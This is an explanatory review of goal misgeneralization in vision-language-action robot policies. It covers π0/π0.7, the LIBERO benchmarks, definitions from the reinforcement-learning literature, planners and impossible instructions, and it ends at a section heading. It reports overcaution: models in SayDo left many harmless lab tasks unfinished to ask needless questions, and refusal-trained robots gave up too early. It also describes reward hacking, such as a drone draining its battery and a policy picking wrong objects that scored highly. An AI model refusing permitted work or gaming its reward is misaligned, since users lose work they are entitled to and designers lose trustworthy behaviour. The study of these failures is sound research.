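# Goal specification and goal misgeneralization in vision-language-action robot policies

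## How a vision-language-action policy works and when its goal counts as wrong

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for the arm and gripper. Developers build it on a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They hope that what the VLM has learned about butter and baskets will help the robot handle them, and it often does. But VLA policies sometimes carry out a smooth, skilful movement on the wrong object. This can be a case of what AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which a policy behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Whether the term applies to a given robot depends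 on how its policy works and on what behaviour the policy was rewarded for or learned to copy in training.

### From images and words to movement

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) divides a vision-language-action system into a perception module that encodes the inputs, a "brain" that combines them, and an action module that produces motor commands. In most current policies, the brain is a pretrained vision-language model.

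The π0 policy from the company Physical Intelligence is a useful example because many later experiments use it or its successors. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) explain in *π0* that the policy receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and a list of the robot's joint angles at each step. It returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions predicted together. A π0 chunk holds 50 actions, or about one second of movement at the robot's top control rate of 50 actions per second. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy receives new images and predicts the next one.

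Image encoders first convert the pictures into tokens, the numerical units a language model also uses for words, so that the VLM can process the pictures and instruction as a single sequence. Black and colleagues started from PaliGemma, an open-source VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added the action expert, a smaller set of weights with 300 million parameters. The action expert starts untrained and generates the actions using the VLM's internal activations. The design has changed little since, but the models have grown. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the VLM has 4 billion parameters and the action expert 860 million. Ai and colleagues also block the training signal from passing back from the action expert into the VLM, which learns instead from a coded, token-by-token version of the same actions.

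Some policies, such as the early VLA policy RT-2, have no separate action expert. RT-2 adds action tokens to the VLM's vocabulary and predicts movements much as a language model predicts the next word. The π policies instead generate continuous values through flow matching, which starts from a chunk of random numbers and shifts it in small steps (ten in π0) until it becomes a plausible chunk of actions. The network predicts the direction and speed of each shift from the images, joint angles and instruction. Developers train it by blending a demonstrated chunk with random noise and having it predict the straight path from the noise to the demonstration. The starting noise doesn't depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the arm only through the predicted shifts. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to measure the instruction's influence.

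The demonstrations mostly come from people who steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Black and colleagues trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and then fine-tuned it on smaller, more carefully chosen sets. Fitting a policy to recordings in this way is called imitation learning or, in its plainest form, behaviour cloning. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

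$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, 𝒟 for the recordings, *a* for a chunk of actions, *o* for the recent images and joint positions, and *C* for the prompt, which in most policies is just the instruction. Training adjusts the weights until the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible, given what the cameras showed and what the instruction asked for. (Flow matching optimizes an approximation to this quantity.)

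The formula does not measure whether the butter ended up in the basket. A policy can therefore imitate closely and still fail, because small errors add up once the robot acts on its own and drifts into situations that the recordings do not cover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIBERO* that one training method sometimes reached the lowest imitation loss without a good success rate, while another with a higher loss did better. More importantly here, the formula cannot distinguish reaching for the butter from reaching for a particular spot if the butter was in that spot in every recording. Both call for identical movements, so the training objective gives them the same score.

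### The LIBERO benchmark

Most experiments on wrong goals in VLA policies build on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Liu and colleagues designed it to study robots that learn one task after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it as a common benchmark. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by human operators and a goal defined by logical conditions on the scene. For example, a goal might require that the bowl is in the top drawer and the drawer is open. The simulator checks these conditions and ends the attempt once they all hold.

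VLA researchers normally report results on four suites of ten tasks each. Three suites each isolate one kind of variation. The fourth, LIBERO-Long, contains the ten long tasks from a mixed collection of 100. The example instructions below paraphrase the task list in *VLA-Trace* (2026).

| Suite | What differs from task to task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, told apart only by where it stands | Put the bowl in the top drawer onto the plate |
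| LIBERO-Object | Which object to pick up | Put the butter in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | What to do, with the same objects in the same places | Put the bowl on the cabinet |
| LIBERO-Long | Several things at once: objects, layouts and longer sequences of steps | Put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket |

Success rates on the standard test are now close to 100%. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 96.9% for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, another widely used policy. But as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test reuses the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals. Only the starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice in the images. A policy can therefore pass just as easily by going to the butter's usual position, without finding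 the butter itself.

Most of the few failures that remain on LIBERO, the standard test, are more mundane than pursuing a wrong goal. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports a manual inspection of LIBERO rollouts (complete attempts at a task), in which imprecise movement was the most frequent cause of failure. In some rollouts the policy picked the wrong object, and in others the robot finished the task but the simulator did not register it.

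### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

The first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and it was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it had learned to move right instead of to get the coin, two goals that led to the same behavior in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced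 the problem.

On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded path τ. Either an agent pursuing some reward produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule from situations to actions with no objective behind it. If reward is low and, on average over the policy's paths,

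$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world they could compute both sides. A policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be came out as an agent with probability 0.9999. A policy that got stuck once its starting position changed came out at 0.07. For anything much larger the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and in CoinRun itself they judged by where the agent went.

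*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of a reward. Its definition covers any learning system that training selects by a score on training data. Such a system's goal has misgeneralized if, in a new situation, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. "Capable" means that the system could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch, though the paper calls this part of the definition provisional. The definition does not assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants to reach it.

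One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The samples fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

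The two definitions differ on a policy that cannot recognize the target in its new position. Langosco and colleagues mention this possibility for the coin and still call the failure goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent that lacks the ability to pursue the intended goal has a capability problem. The difference matters more for robots than for games, because with robots it is often unclear whether a policy can find a moved object in the image.

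### Lack of skill, and rewards that measure the wrong thing

A capability failure occurs when a policy fails at a task because it lacks the skill, whatever goal it pursues. VLA policies often fail this way. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested policies on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar conditions the policies often moved toward something sensible but then executed the task poorly.

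The remedy depends on the type of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward estimate is biased, the agent will also plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Similarly, training that improves a robot's grip would help a policy that fumbles the butter, but a policy that reaches for the soup instead would only grasp the wrong object more skillfully.

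Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery drains dangerously. The drone's reward was flawed, but in CoinRun the reward was correct, and an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues use that low score to distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, in which the policy scores high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in one system, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

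### Can a policy without a reward have the wrong goal?

Most VLA policies learn by imitation and have no training reward, so the definition in Langosco and colleagues, taken literally, does not cover them. The gap is smaller at least on LIBERO, where Liu and colleagues first define each task as a reward problem, with a reward when the goal conditions hold and none otherwise. They then use behaviour cloning as a practical substitute because such sparse rewards are hard to learn from. The goal conditions remain available at test time as a statement of what the designers intended. The broader definition applies directly, since imitation loss is a score on training data like any other. The demonstrations also match the pattern that Shah and colleagues describe, in which the feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal.

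A more serious doubt is whether such a policy has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization only where training is varied enough to produce robust skills, because learners in narrow environments tend to memorize sequences of actions. Fifty demonstrations of one task in an almost fixed layout may well be too narrow. Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as rote recall. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, a policy asked to fetch it still went to the usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. A policy that merely replays a motion is closer to a "device" than to an agent with the wrong goal. However, Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which policies do more than replay motions, because the instruction selects a familiar behaviour and visual feedback then adapts how the arm carries it out.

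The grid-world experiment suggests testing this by starting the arm from an unfamiliar pose. If the arm still reaches the old spot, it is steering there, and "go to that spot" is a fair description of its goal. If it repeats the old motion and ends up somewhere else, there is little reason to say it has a goal. The result could differ between policies. Where the arm does steer, the term "goal" seems justified, as long as it describes behaviour and not an inner wish. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses similarly cautious wording, describing policies that behave "as if" they were pursuing a proxy.

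Robotics researchers mostly use other names for goal misgeneralization. Fang, Feng and colleagues refer to "counterfactual failures", and Zhou and colleagues refer to memorization. Zhang and colleagues distinguish scene shortcuts from instruction shortcuts. In a scene shortcut, the policy does the task it usually saw in that scene during training, whatever the instruction says. In an instruction shortcut, it goes to the place where the named object stood in training.

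### Butter, soup, or nothing

Suppose a robot is told to put the butter in the basket. The table also holds a can of alphabet soup, and the objects are in an arrangement that was not in its training data. In one rollout, the arm picks up the soup cleanly and drops it in the basket. In another, it closes the gripper just beside the butter, and in a third, it freezes in mid-air. LIBERO scores all three as zero because the butter is not in the basket.

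Fetching the soup is the candidate for goal misgeneralization, because the arm moves competently but does what a different request would call for. One rollout proves little, so one has to show that the arm goes for the soup repeatedly, and then that the policy could have fetched the butter. Fang, Feng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three policies. They asked for objects that had only been background in training, then repeated the requests with the usual training object removed from the scene. Average success doubled from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Many of the earlier failures therefore happened because the policies were drawn to the familiar object, not because they lacked the skill. But OpenVLA-OFT reached only 14.4% even without the familiar object, so most of its failures could still be due to a lack of skill. Removing an object may also simply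 make the scene easier to work in.

It also matters why the arm went to the soup. The robot may have usually fetched the soup in this scene, or the soup may now stand where the butter used to be. Or the policy may be unable to tell soup from butter, which Shah and colleagues would call a capability failure. Moving the soup helps to separate these explanations. If the arm follows the can, it is responding to the can, but if it returns to the empty spot, it is responding to the location.

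The near miss looks like a capability failure and usually is one. Contact with the named object helps to confirm this. Fang, Feng and colleagues report a grounding rate, the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the named object, whether or not the robot completes the task. In their altered spatial tasks, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of rollouts but succeeded in only 34.4%, so it often reached the object and could not finish. Contact is limited evidence, however, because π0 also touched the old training object in 37.1% of rollouts in the same tasks. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so it must have touched both objects in some rollouts. Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes, which is less likely to be accidental.

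A near miss can result from a wrong goal as well as from a poor grip. If the butter has moved by only a few centimetres, a gripper that closes beside it may have closed exactly where the butter used to be. Zhou and colleagues saw arms return to the remembered location after small displacements. Moving the butter further distinguishes the two explanations. If the gripper still closes just beside the butter, the policy's goal is to reach the butter and it grips badly, but if the gripper keeps closing at the original location, the goal is to reach that location.

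A frozen arm gives the least evidence about a policy's goal, because standing still is no more consistent with one goal than with another. Shah and colleagues describe an equivalent case in a game, where an agent given an upside-down view got stuck near the top of the map, and they count it as a capability failure. Returning the objects to their familiar arrangement would show whether the policy lacks the skill entirely or has it only in that arrangement.

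None of the three rollouts is reward hacking if the policy learned purely by imitation, since there was no reward to exploit. If training used a visual reward model, which scores a rollout from its video and the instruction, the soup rollout might be reward hacking, and one would have to check the score it received. *CriticHack* (2026) reports cases in which picking the wrong object scored far above the average rollout of the untrained policy and became more common as training went on.

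## Instructions, subgoal images and other ways to state a goal

The instruction "Put the butter in the basket" specifies an object and its destination, but not which of two packs of butter to take, how to grip it, how fast to move or when to stop. A policy fills those gaps with whatever its training made likely. Developers have therefore added other ways to state the goal while the robot is running. A person or a second model can supply a sentence for each step, a picture of the desired result, a mark on the camera image, or labels for speed and quality. These additions make the goal more specific, but many of them come from a model that also makes mistakes.

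### One sentence for the whole task

A one-sentence instruction works well when the task has only one step. *LADDER* (2026) presents a benchmark of 145 simulated tasks, each with one to ten pick-and-place steps, and tests π0.5 and a policy similar to π0 without further training on these tasks. When given the whole instruction at once, the policies succeeded in 85.4% of one-step rollouts, 26.9% of two-step rollouts and none of the five-step rollouts.

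Longer tasks also give the arm more chances to fumble, so the drop alone does not show that the policies lost track of the goal. The benchmark therefore includes runs in which a VLM split the instruction into steps, sent them to the same policies one at a time, and checked the camera image before moving on. Success on two-step tasks rose to 58.4%. Some of that gain could come from the retries that the checks allowed. But on tasks such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", splitting the instruction without checks or retries raised success from 0.6% to 39.9%. The separate sentences can name the objects to move, so the policy no longer has to interpret "except".

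*APT* (2026) examines failures on prompts that chain several tasks. π0.5 failed all 20 of its trials. In 12 it did the wrong subtask or switched between subtasks at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it misidentified the target within a subtask, so none of the failures came from poor execution. A policy trained with the paper's method completed 13 of 20 trials, though it sometimes put the object in the box and then didn't close the box as instructed.

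### A sentence for each step

Many recent systems use a second model to write step-by-step instructions for the policy. In Hi Robot (2025), a VLM takes the user's request and the current image and writes the next subtask for a VLA policy to carry out. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar system, in which the planning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives the VLA policy Gemini Robotics 1.5 a plain-language instruction for each step. The planning model's successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can call any VLA policy that a developer registers as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

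A subtask sentence specifies what the robot should do now but leaves the grip and path to the policy, and it usually doesn't specify when the step is over. The policies in *LADDER* keep moving until something stops them, so the planner needs a rule for when to go on to the next step. Under one such rule, the planner goes on when the gripper opens after being closed for a while. This suggests that the arm has put something down, but doesn't show that it was the right object. *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) instead defines each subgoal by a target, an intended change and a completion criterion. For the butter, these could be the pack of butter, its move from table to basket, and the condition that it is inside the basket. The planning model checks the criterion afterwards and writes a recovery step if the check fails.

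A person can also supply the step-by-step instructions. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of this coaching to train a high-level policy that chooses the next subtask from the camera images, the overall task and the subtasks so far. On five unfamiliar tasks, this policy roughly matched the live coach. The robot could therefore learn to do a new task without a coach or new recordings of arm movements, provided that the underlying policy followed the individual instructions.

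### Goal images, sketches and pointing

Some goals are hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A goal image shows how the scene should look at the end of a task, and a subgoal image shows how it should look a few seconds from now. An image from the front camera shows where the objects should be, while one from a wrist camera can also show how the gripper should hold them.

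However, a picture does not show which of its details matter. An image of the butter in the basket also shows the soup somewhere on the table, and it would look the same whether the user wants the soup to stay there or does not care where it is. A single still picture also cannot easily express a condition such as "only if the basket is empty". *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes goal images as rich but expensive to generate, and language as flexible but sometimes ambiguous.

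Sketches and pointing need less detail. A line drawn over the camera image shows the gripper's rough path. RT-Trajectory, an earlier robot policy, learned to follow such lines from sketches that software had traced over recorded movements. The line does not specify what the gripper should achieve along the way, and a policy that follows it closely is unlikely to adjust if the object moves. A point on the image shows which object or place the user means, even if the policy does not understand its name. The user still needs to add a verb to say what to do there, and the point no longer marks the target once the object or the camera moves.

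*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) shows why commands that don't name an object can be useful. In one task, the planner correctly told the policy to "grasp the screw", but the policy did not recognize the screw and repeatedly picked up another object. The planner could order it to drop that object, but repeating the original command didn't help. The paper argues that "move up and left" would probably have worked, and its policies are trained to accept several styles of command for this reason. The error looks like a capability failure, because the policy could not connect the word to the screw. A movement command doesn't depend on that connection, but it requires the planner to locate the screw.

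Developers can also state a goal as code or as logical conditions, much as LIBERO does for scoring. The same review calls code precise but brittle. For example, TiPToP, one of the systems in *LADDER*, translates the instruction into logical conditions and searches for movements that would satisfy them, but it found no plan for 50.9% of its subgoals.

### The full prompt of π0.7

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, combines most of these channels. Its predecessors received only a short text. Ai and colleagues give an example prompt for peeling vegetables, whose parts appear below next to the rate at which training leaves them out.

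| Part of the prompt | Example | What it fixes | How often training omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal images | Up to three pictures, one per camera | Where objects and grippers should be shortly | In 75% of examples |
| Task | Peel vegetables | The overall aim | Rate not given |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | What to do now | In 30% of examples with subgoal images |
| Speed | 8000 | How long the whole rollout should take | With all labels in 15%, alone in another 5% |
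| Quality | 5 | How well to do it, from 1 to 5 | As for speed |
| Mistake | False | Whether this stretch contains an error | As for speed |
| Control mode | Joint | Whether actions set joint angles or the gripper's position | Never |

The speed label is a number of time steps, so a lower number means faster work. At 50 steps per second, 8000 steps last 2 minutes and 40 seconds. During training, the label is the length of the demonstration, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Human annotators supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes.

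Training omits parts at random so that the policy can work with whichever parts are available at run time. A subgoal image shows the policy a future scene, so it only has to work out which movement leads there from the present one. Ai and colleagues found that the model learns this much faster than it learns from text, so they include the images in only a quarter of examples. They sometimes remove the subtask sentence from those examples because the image can replace it.

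The mistake label is relevant to wrong goals because annotators can apply it when a robot does the wrong subtask, as well as when it drops something. The training data therefore include stretches in which the robot skilfully does something other than what the prompt asks for, and the label lets the policy distinguish these from correct behaviour. In the 15% of examples without any labels, nothing in the prompt marks such a stretch as wrong. This probably matters little in normal use, since the developers always set the label to "false" at run time, but it is a reason to be careful about running the policy without the label.

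### Better results from worse data

These labels let π0.7 learn from recordings that most developers would discard, including failed attempts and rollouts by earlier policies. Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels were necessary by training on recordings of people remotely controlling robots to fold T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by speed and quality of the fold, then made four training sets from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. For each set, they trained one model with labels and one without.

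With labels, performance kept improving as the training set grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make the model worse. Imitation training treats a neat fold and a sloppy one as equally correct responses to the prompt "fold the shirt", so the policy learns a mixture of both. Adding the quality score to the prompt lets the policy distinguish them, and the developers can then ask for the neat one. The sloppy recordings may still teach the policy something useful, such as how to continue from an awkward position.

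A separate comparison covered laundry, espresso making and box building. Removing either the labels or the rollouts of earlier policies from training reduced performance on every task, most clearly in successes per hour.

The folding experiment measures how well the robot does a task, using only recordings of that task, so it doesn't show that labels would stop a policy from fetching soup instead of butter. The labels are only as good as the annotators' judgement, since "quality: 5" is a request for behaviour like the rollouts that people gave a 5. In that respect a quality score resembles a reward, although π0.7 receives it as an input and isn't trained to increase it.

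### How π0.7 turns a task into movement

At run time, π0.7 relies on two other models. A high-level policy with the same architecture chooses the subtask, unless a person does so. A world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the cameras will show, then draws the subgoal images. In simplified form, Ai and colleagues generate the images *g* and the action chunk *a* as

$$g \sim p_{\psi}(g \mid o, \hat{\ell}, m), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, \ell, \hat{\ell}, g, m, c)$$

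where *o* stands for what the robot observes, ℓ for the task sentence, ℓ̂ for the subtask sentence, *m* for the speed, quality and mistake labels, and *c* for the control mode.

The world model starts from BAGEL, an image generator and editor with 14 billion parameters. Ai and colleagues train it on recordings that annotators have divided into well-labelled segments. It learns to generate the images from the end of a segment, given the subtask and the images from some point in that segment. The team found that label quality had a large effect on the generated images, especially the accuracy of each segment's start and end. The training data also includes first-person videos of people doing tasks, other videos, and image-editing examples, so that the model retains knowledge that robot recordings lack.

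To teach the policy to use subgoal images, Ai and colleagues show it real future frames from its training recordings, a quarter of them from the end of the segment and the rest from up to four seconds ahead. They also add many images generated by the world model, because otherwise the policy would learn from perfect images and then receive imperfect ones on the robot.

The loop runs as follows:

1. The developers set the labels. They always ask for a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and for a duration shorter than about 85% of the recorded rollouts of that task.
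2. The high-level policy or a person gives the first subtask, and the world model draws what the scene should look like when it is done.
3. The policy predicts 50 actions, carries out 15 or 25 of them, and predicts again from new camera images.
4. The world model draws new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it does not.

Generating a set of subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime using the latest images it has. After the subtask changes, the policy may therefore act on a new instruction and an old image for a second or more. At 50 actions per second, that is about 60 actions.

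The pictures helped most when the instructions were difficult. They improved results on requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" and during coaching on the kitchen tasks. They were critical in one test where the robot had to reverse a familiar task. On simpler new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones, the policy did about equally well with and without them.

The formula also shows that the world model receives the subtask but not the overall task. Its picture can therefore help the policy interpret a subtask, but it is not an independent check on whether the subtask was right. If the high-level policy writes "pick up the soup" when the user asked for butter, the world model will generate a picture of a gripper holding soup, and the policy will receive a matching sentence and picture. The only sign of the error in its prompt will be the original task sentence.

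### Errors from the planner and the picture

An obedient policy fetches the soup in this situation. The robot as a whole has pursued the wrong goal, but the policy followed its latest instruction exactly, so it did not misgeneralize its goal. To tell a planner's mistake from goal misgeneralization in the policy, researchers need a record of the subtask sentences and pictures as well as a video of the arm. Obedience can even make the result of a planner's mistake worse, because a policy that relied on the scene instead of the instruction might have fetched the butter anyway, if that was the usual task in the scene.

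*TouchWorld* (2026) distinguishes between a planner choosing the wrong subtask for the scene and choosing the right one but giving the policy a goal outside its training. As the screw example shows, the second failure can still leave the wrong object in the gripper. *TouchWorld* also found that a planner with 4 billion parameters, trained on labelled subtasks and given a memory of what it had done, did better than an untrained planner eight times its size. A record of what has already happened seems to matter more here than general ability.

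*LADDER* measured several planning skills separately, using still images so that the robot's own errors could not affect the results. The results for three models follow.

| Skill | Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the instruction into the correct steps | 90.3% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| Recognizes a finished step | 54.0% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| Recognizes an unfinished step | 97.8% | 96.6% | 86.4% |
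| Tracks the whole state of the scene correctly | 69.6% | 70.8% | 53.2% |
| Chooses a valid next step | 76.6% | 81.4% | 85.4% |

The models are good at planning but worse at tracking their progress through a plan. Almost a quarter of the next steps chosen by Gemini Robotics-ER 2 were invalid, and each would have given the policy a wrong subtask. The model also failed to recognize nearly half of the finished steps. This is the safer kind of error if the policy can simply try again, but a policy that follows the instruction literally might pick a carrot up off the plate in order to put it there again. GPT-6 Astra more often treated an unfinished step as complete, which would leave part of the task undone.

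Google DeepMind's own tests also suggest that progress is hard to judge. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models they tested. It was more accurate (91.3%) at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. They also tested it as a planner for a real VLA policy, a simulated one, and a person controlling the robot remotely, and it beat its predecessor in all three settings. The test with a person is a helpful control because it largely removes the policy's errors from the result. The company has since released a newer VLA model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces as the company's most capable, but these planning results are for ER 2.

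In the complete rollouts in *LADDER*, between 32.6% and 43.4% of subgoals failed because planners that didn't check each step moved on too early. Checking the camera image reduced this to 3.4%. Most of the remaining failures came from the policies. Even with correct subgoals and a perfect signal for when each was complete, the policies finished only 29.6% of tasks, compared with about 25% when directed by the best real planners. A better planner could therefore add only a few percentage points with these policies. GPT-6 Astra finished 62.0% of tasks by calling simple movement commands directly, without a VLA policy, although it had exact depth measurements from the simulator.

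The balance can be different when the goals are pictures or something similar. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied a simulated pushing task in which a planner sets targets as compressed descriptions of future scenes. The controller succeeded in 73.3% of attempts when the targets came from real recordings, and the paper attributes the full system's main failure to the targets its planner generated. This is only indirect evidence about π0.7, because those targets are not images and the controller is not a VLA policy. Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 with and without generated pictures. Similarly replacing those pictures with real frames from a successful rollout would show how many of π0.7's failures begin with a bad picture.

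## Ambiguous, impossible and unsafe instructions

Even a simply worded instruction can be ambiguous, impossible or unsafe in a particular scene. A robot told to "put the butter in the basket" may be facing two packs of butter, no butter, or one pack beside a full glass of water that it could knock over. A sensible person would ask which pack was meant in the first case, report that there is no butter in the second, and move carefully in the third. A basic VLA policy cannot ask or report, because it outputs only movements.

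### Two packs of butter

When an instruction fits several objects, a VLA policy moves toward one of them without showing the user that there was a choice. A policy can also move toward an object when the instruction has no content. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a request for salad dressing with strings such as "xxx", the policy still reached for the salad dressing along nearly the same path.

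Some methods try to fill in missing details without asking the user. InSpire, one of several that Xu and colleagues review, makes the policy state where the target is relative to the robot before acting. This helps when the camera can supply the missing detail, but no camera image shows which pack the user wants. AskToAct, from the same review, first trains on deliberately incomplete requests to detect what is missing, then on sample dialogues to learn to ask for it. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) adds this kind of dialogue to a robot policy to clarify the instruction before the arm moves.

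It is harder to decide when a question is worth asking. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the policy proposes several action sequences, and a VLM compares their predicted outcomes with the instruction. If one sequence would fetch salted butter and another unsalted, both fit a request for butter, and the robot should ask. If none would fetch butter, a question won't help, and the system requests further training for the policy. The VLM's confidence doesn't reliably indicate which case applies, so the method calibrates it with conformal prediction. This technique uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff so that the options above it include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The rate holds only if new situations resemble the examples.

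A robot that asks too many questions is tiresome to use. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested VLMs that controlled a simulated robot arm or said what a robot should do. To measure excessive questioning, it included harmless tasks that the models should simply have completed. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 32% and 41% of the harmless laboratory tasks unfinished, mostly because they stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. In the household tasks, the figures were only 4% and 6%, so the models' caution depended heavily on the kind of scene.

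### No butter on the table

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) classifies the situations in which a robot should not carry out an instruction. In a "missing referent" case, the instruction refers to something that isn't there, such as butter that someone has finished. An instruction can also contradict itself, ask for something physically impossible, require an ability the robot lacks, or rest on a false premise, as when the robot is asked to close a drawer that is already closed.

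Zhou and colleagues' policy, which closed its gripper where the salad dressing used to stand, shows one default response to a missing object. To measure such responses more widely, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) created 1,413 impossible instructions for *ConflictVLA-Bench* by rewriting LIBERO instructions and leaving the scenes unchanged. They gave these to eight VLA policies, each from five starting states. For every rollout, they also ran the same policy from the same state with the original, valid instruction. For four of the policies, the table gives the share of rollouts in which the policy completed the original task.

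| Policy | Valid instruction | Self-contradictory | Absent object or destination | False spatial description | Physically impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 40.1% | 49.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 59.0% |

When the instruction named something absent, π0.5 did the usual task anyway in about three quarters of rollouts. A home robot that did this might be asked for butter when there is none and bring soup, because it usually fetches soup. Not every entry in the table is a failure of this kind. If a user asks for "the bowl on the left" and the only bowl is on the right, most people would bring that bowl, perhaps mentioning that it was on the right.

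Hou and colleagues show that OpenVLA's low figures mostly reflect failed attempts at the task rather than caution. They selected the cases where a policy completed the valid task and failed the invalid one, and compared the two movements. On average, the arms still made 59% to 74% of their normal approach toward the original object, depending on the policy. The size of the movements fell by only 13% to 37%, whereas a robot that had declined the task would have stayed still. Hou and colleagues call this "failed persistence", which has the same effect on the success rate as a refusal.

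Hou and colleagues tried prompting the policies to check the instruction and hold back if it was invalid, but this did not solve the problem. With the prompt, π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that predicts actions as tokens, completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under invalid instructions. But its success on valid instructions fell by 38.8 points, so the prompt disrupted the policy more than it helped it reject invalid instructions. This isn't surprising, since policies trained only on demonstrations of completed tasks have had little chance to learn what "hold back" means.

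Developers can instead train a policy to refuse. Hou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hsieh and colleagues that trains a VLA policy to detect a false premise and reply with a clarification or correction before acting. *RationalVLA* (2025) trains a single system to reject defective instructions and carry out valid ones, and compares it with a separate VLM that screens instructions for an ordinary policy. The separate VLM can block defective instructions, but it doesn't help the policy understand valid ones with unfamiliar wording.

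Refusal training can also make a robot refuse too readily. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot navigates to a named object and must report "not found" if the object isn't in the place described. Simply adding that option and training by imitation can make the robot give up before it has searched properly. A robot that sees no butter on the table can't yet conclude that there is none, because the butter may be behind the milk. A policy that acts on the current camera image has no obvious way to tell whether an object is absent or just out of sight, and someone has to decide how long it should search.

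### A glass beside the butter

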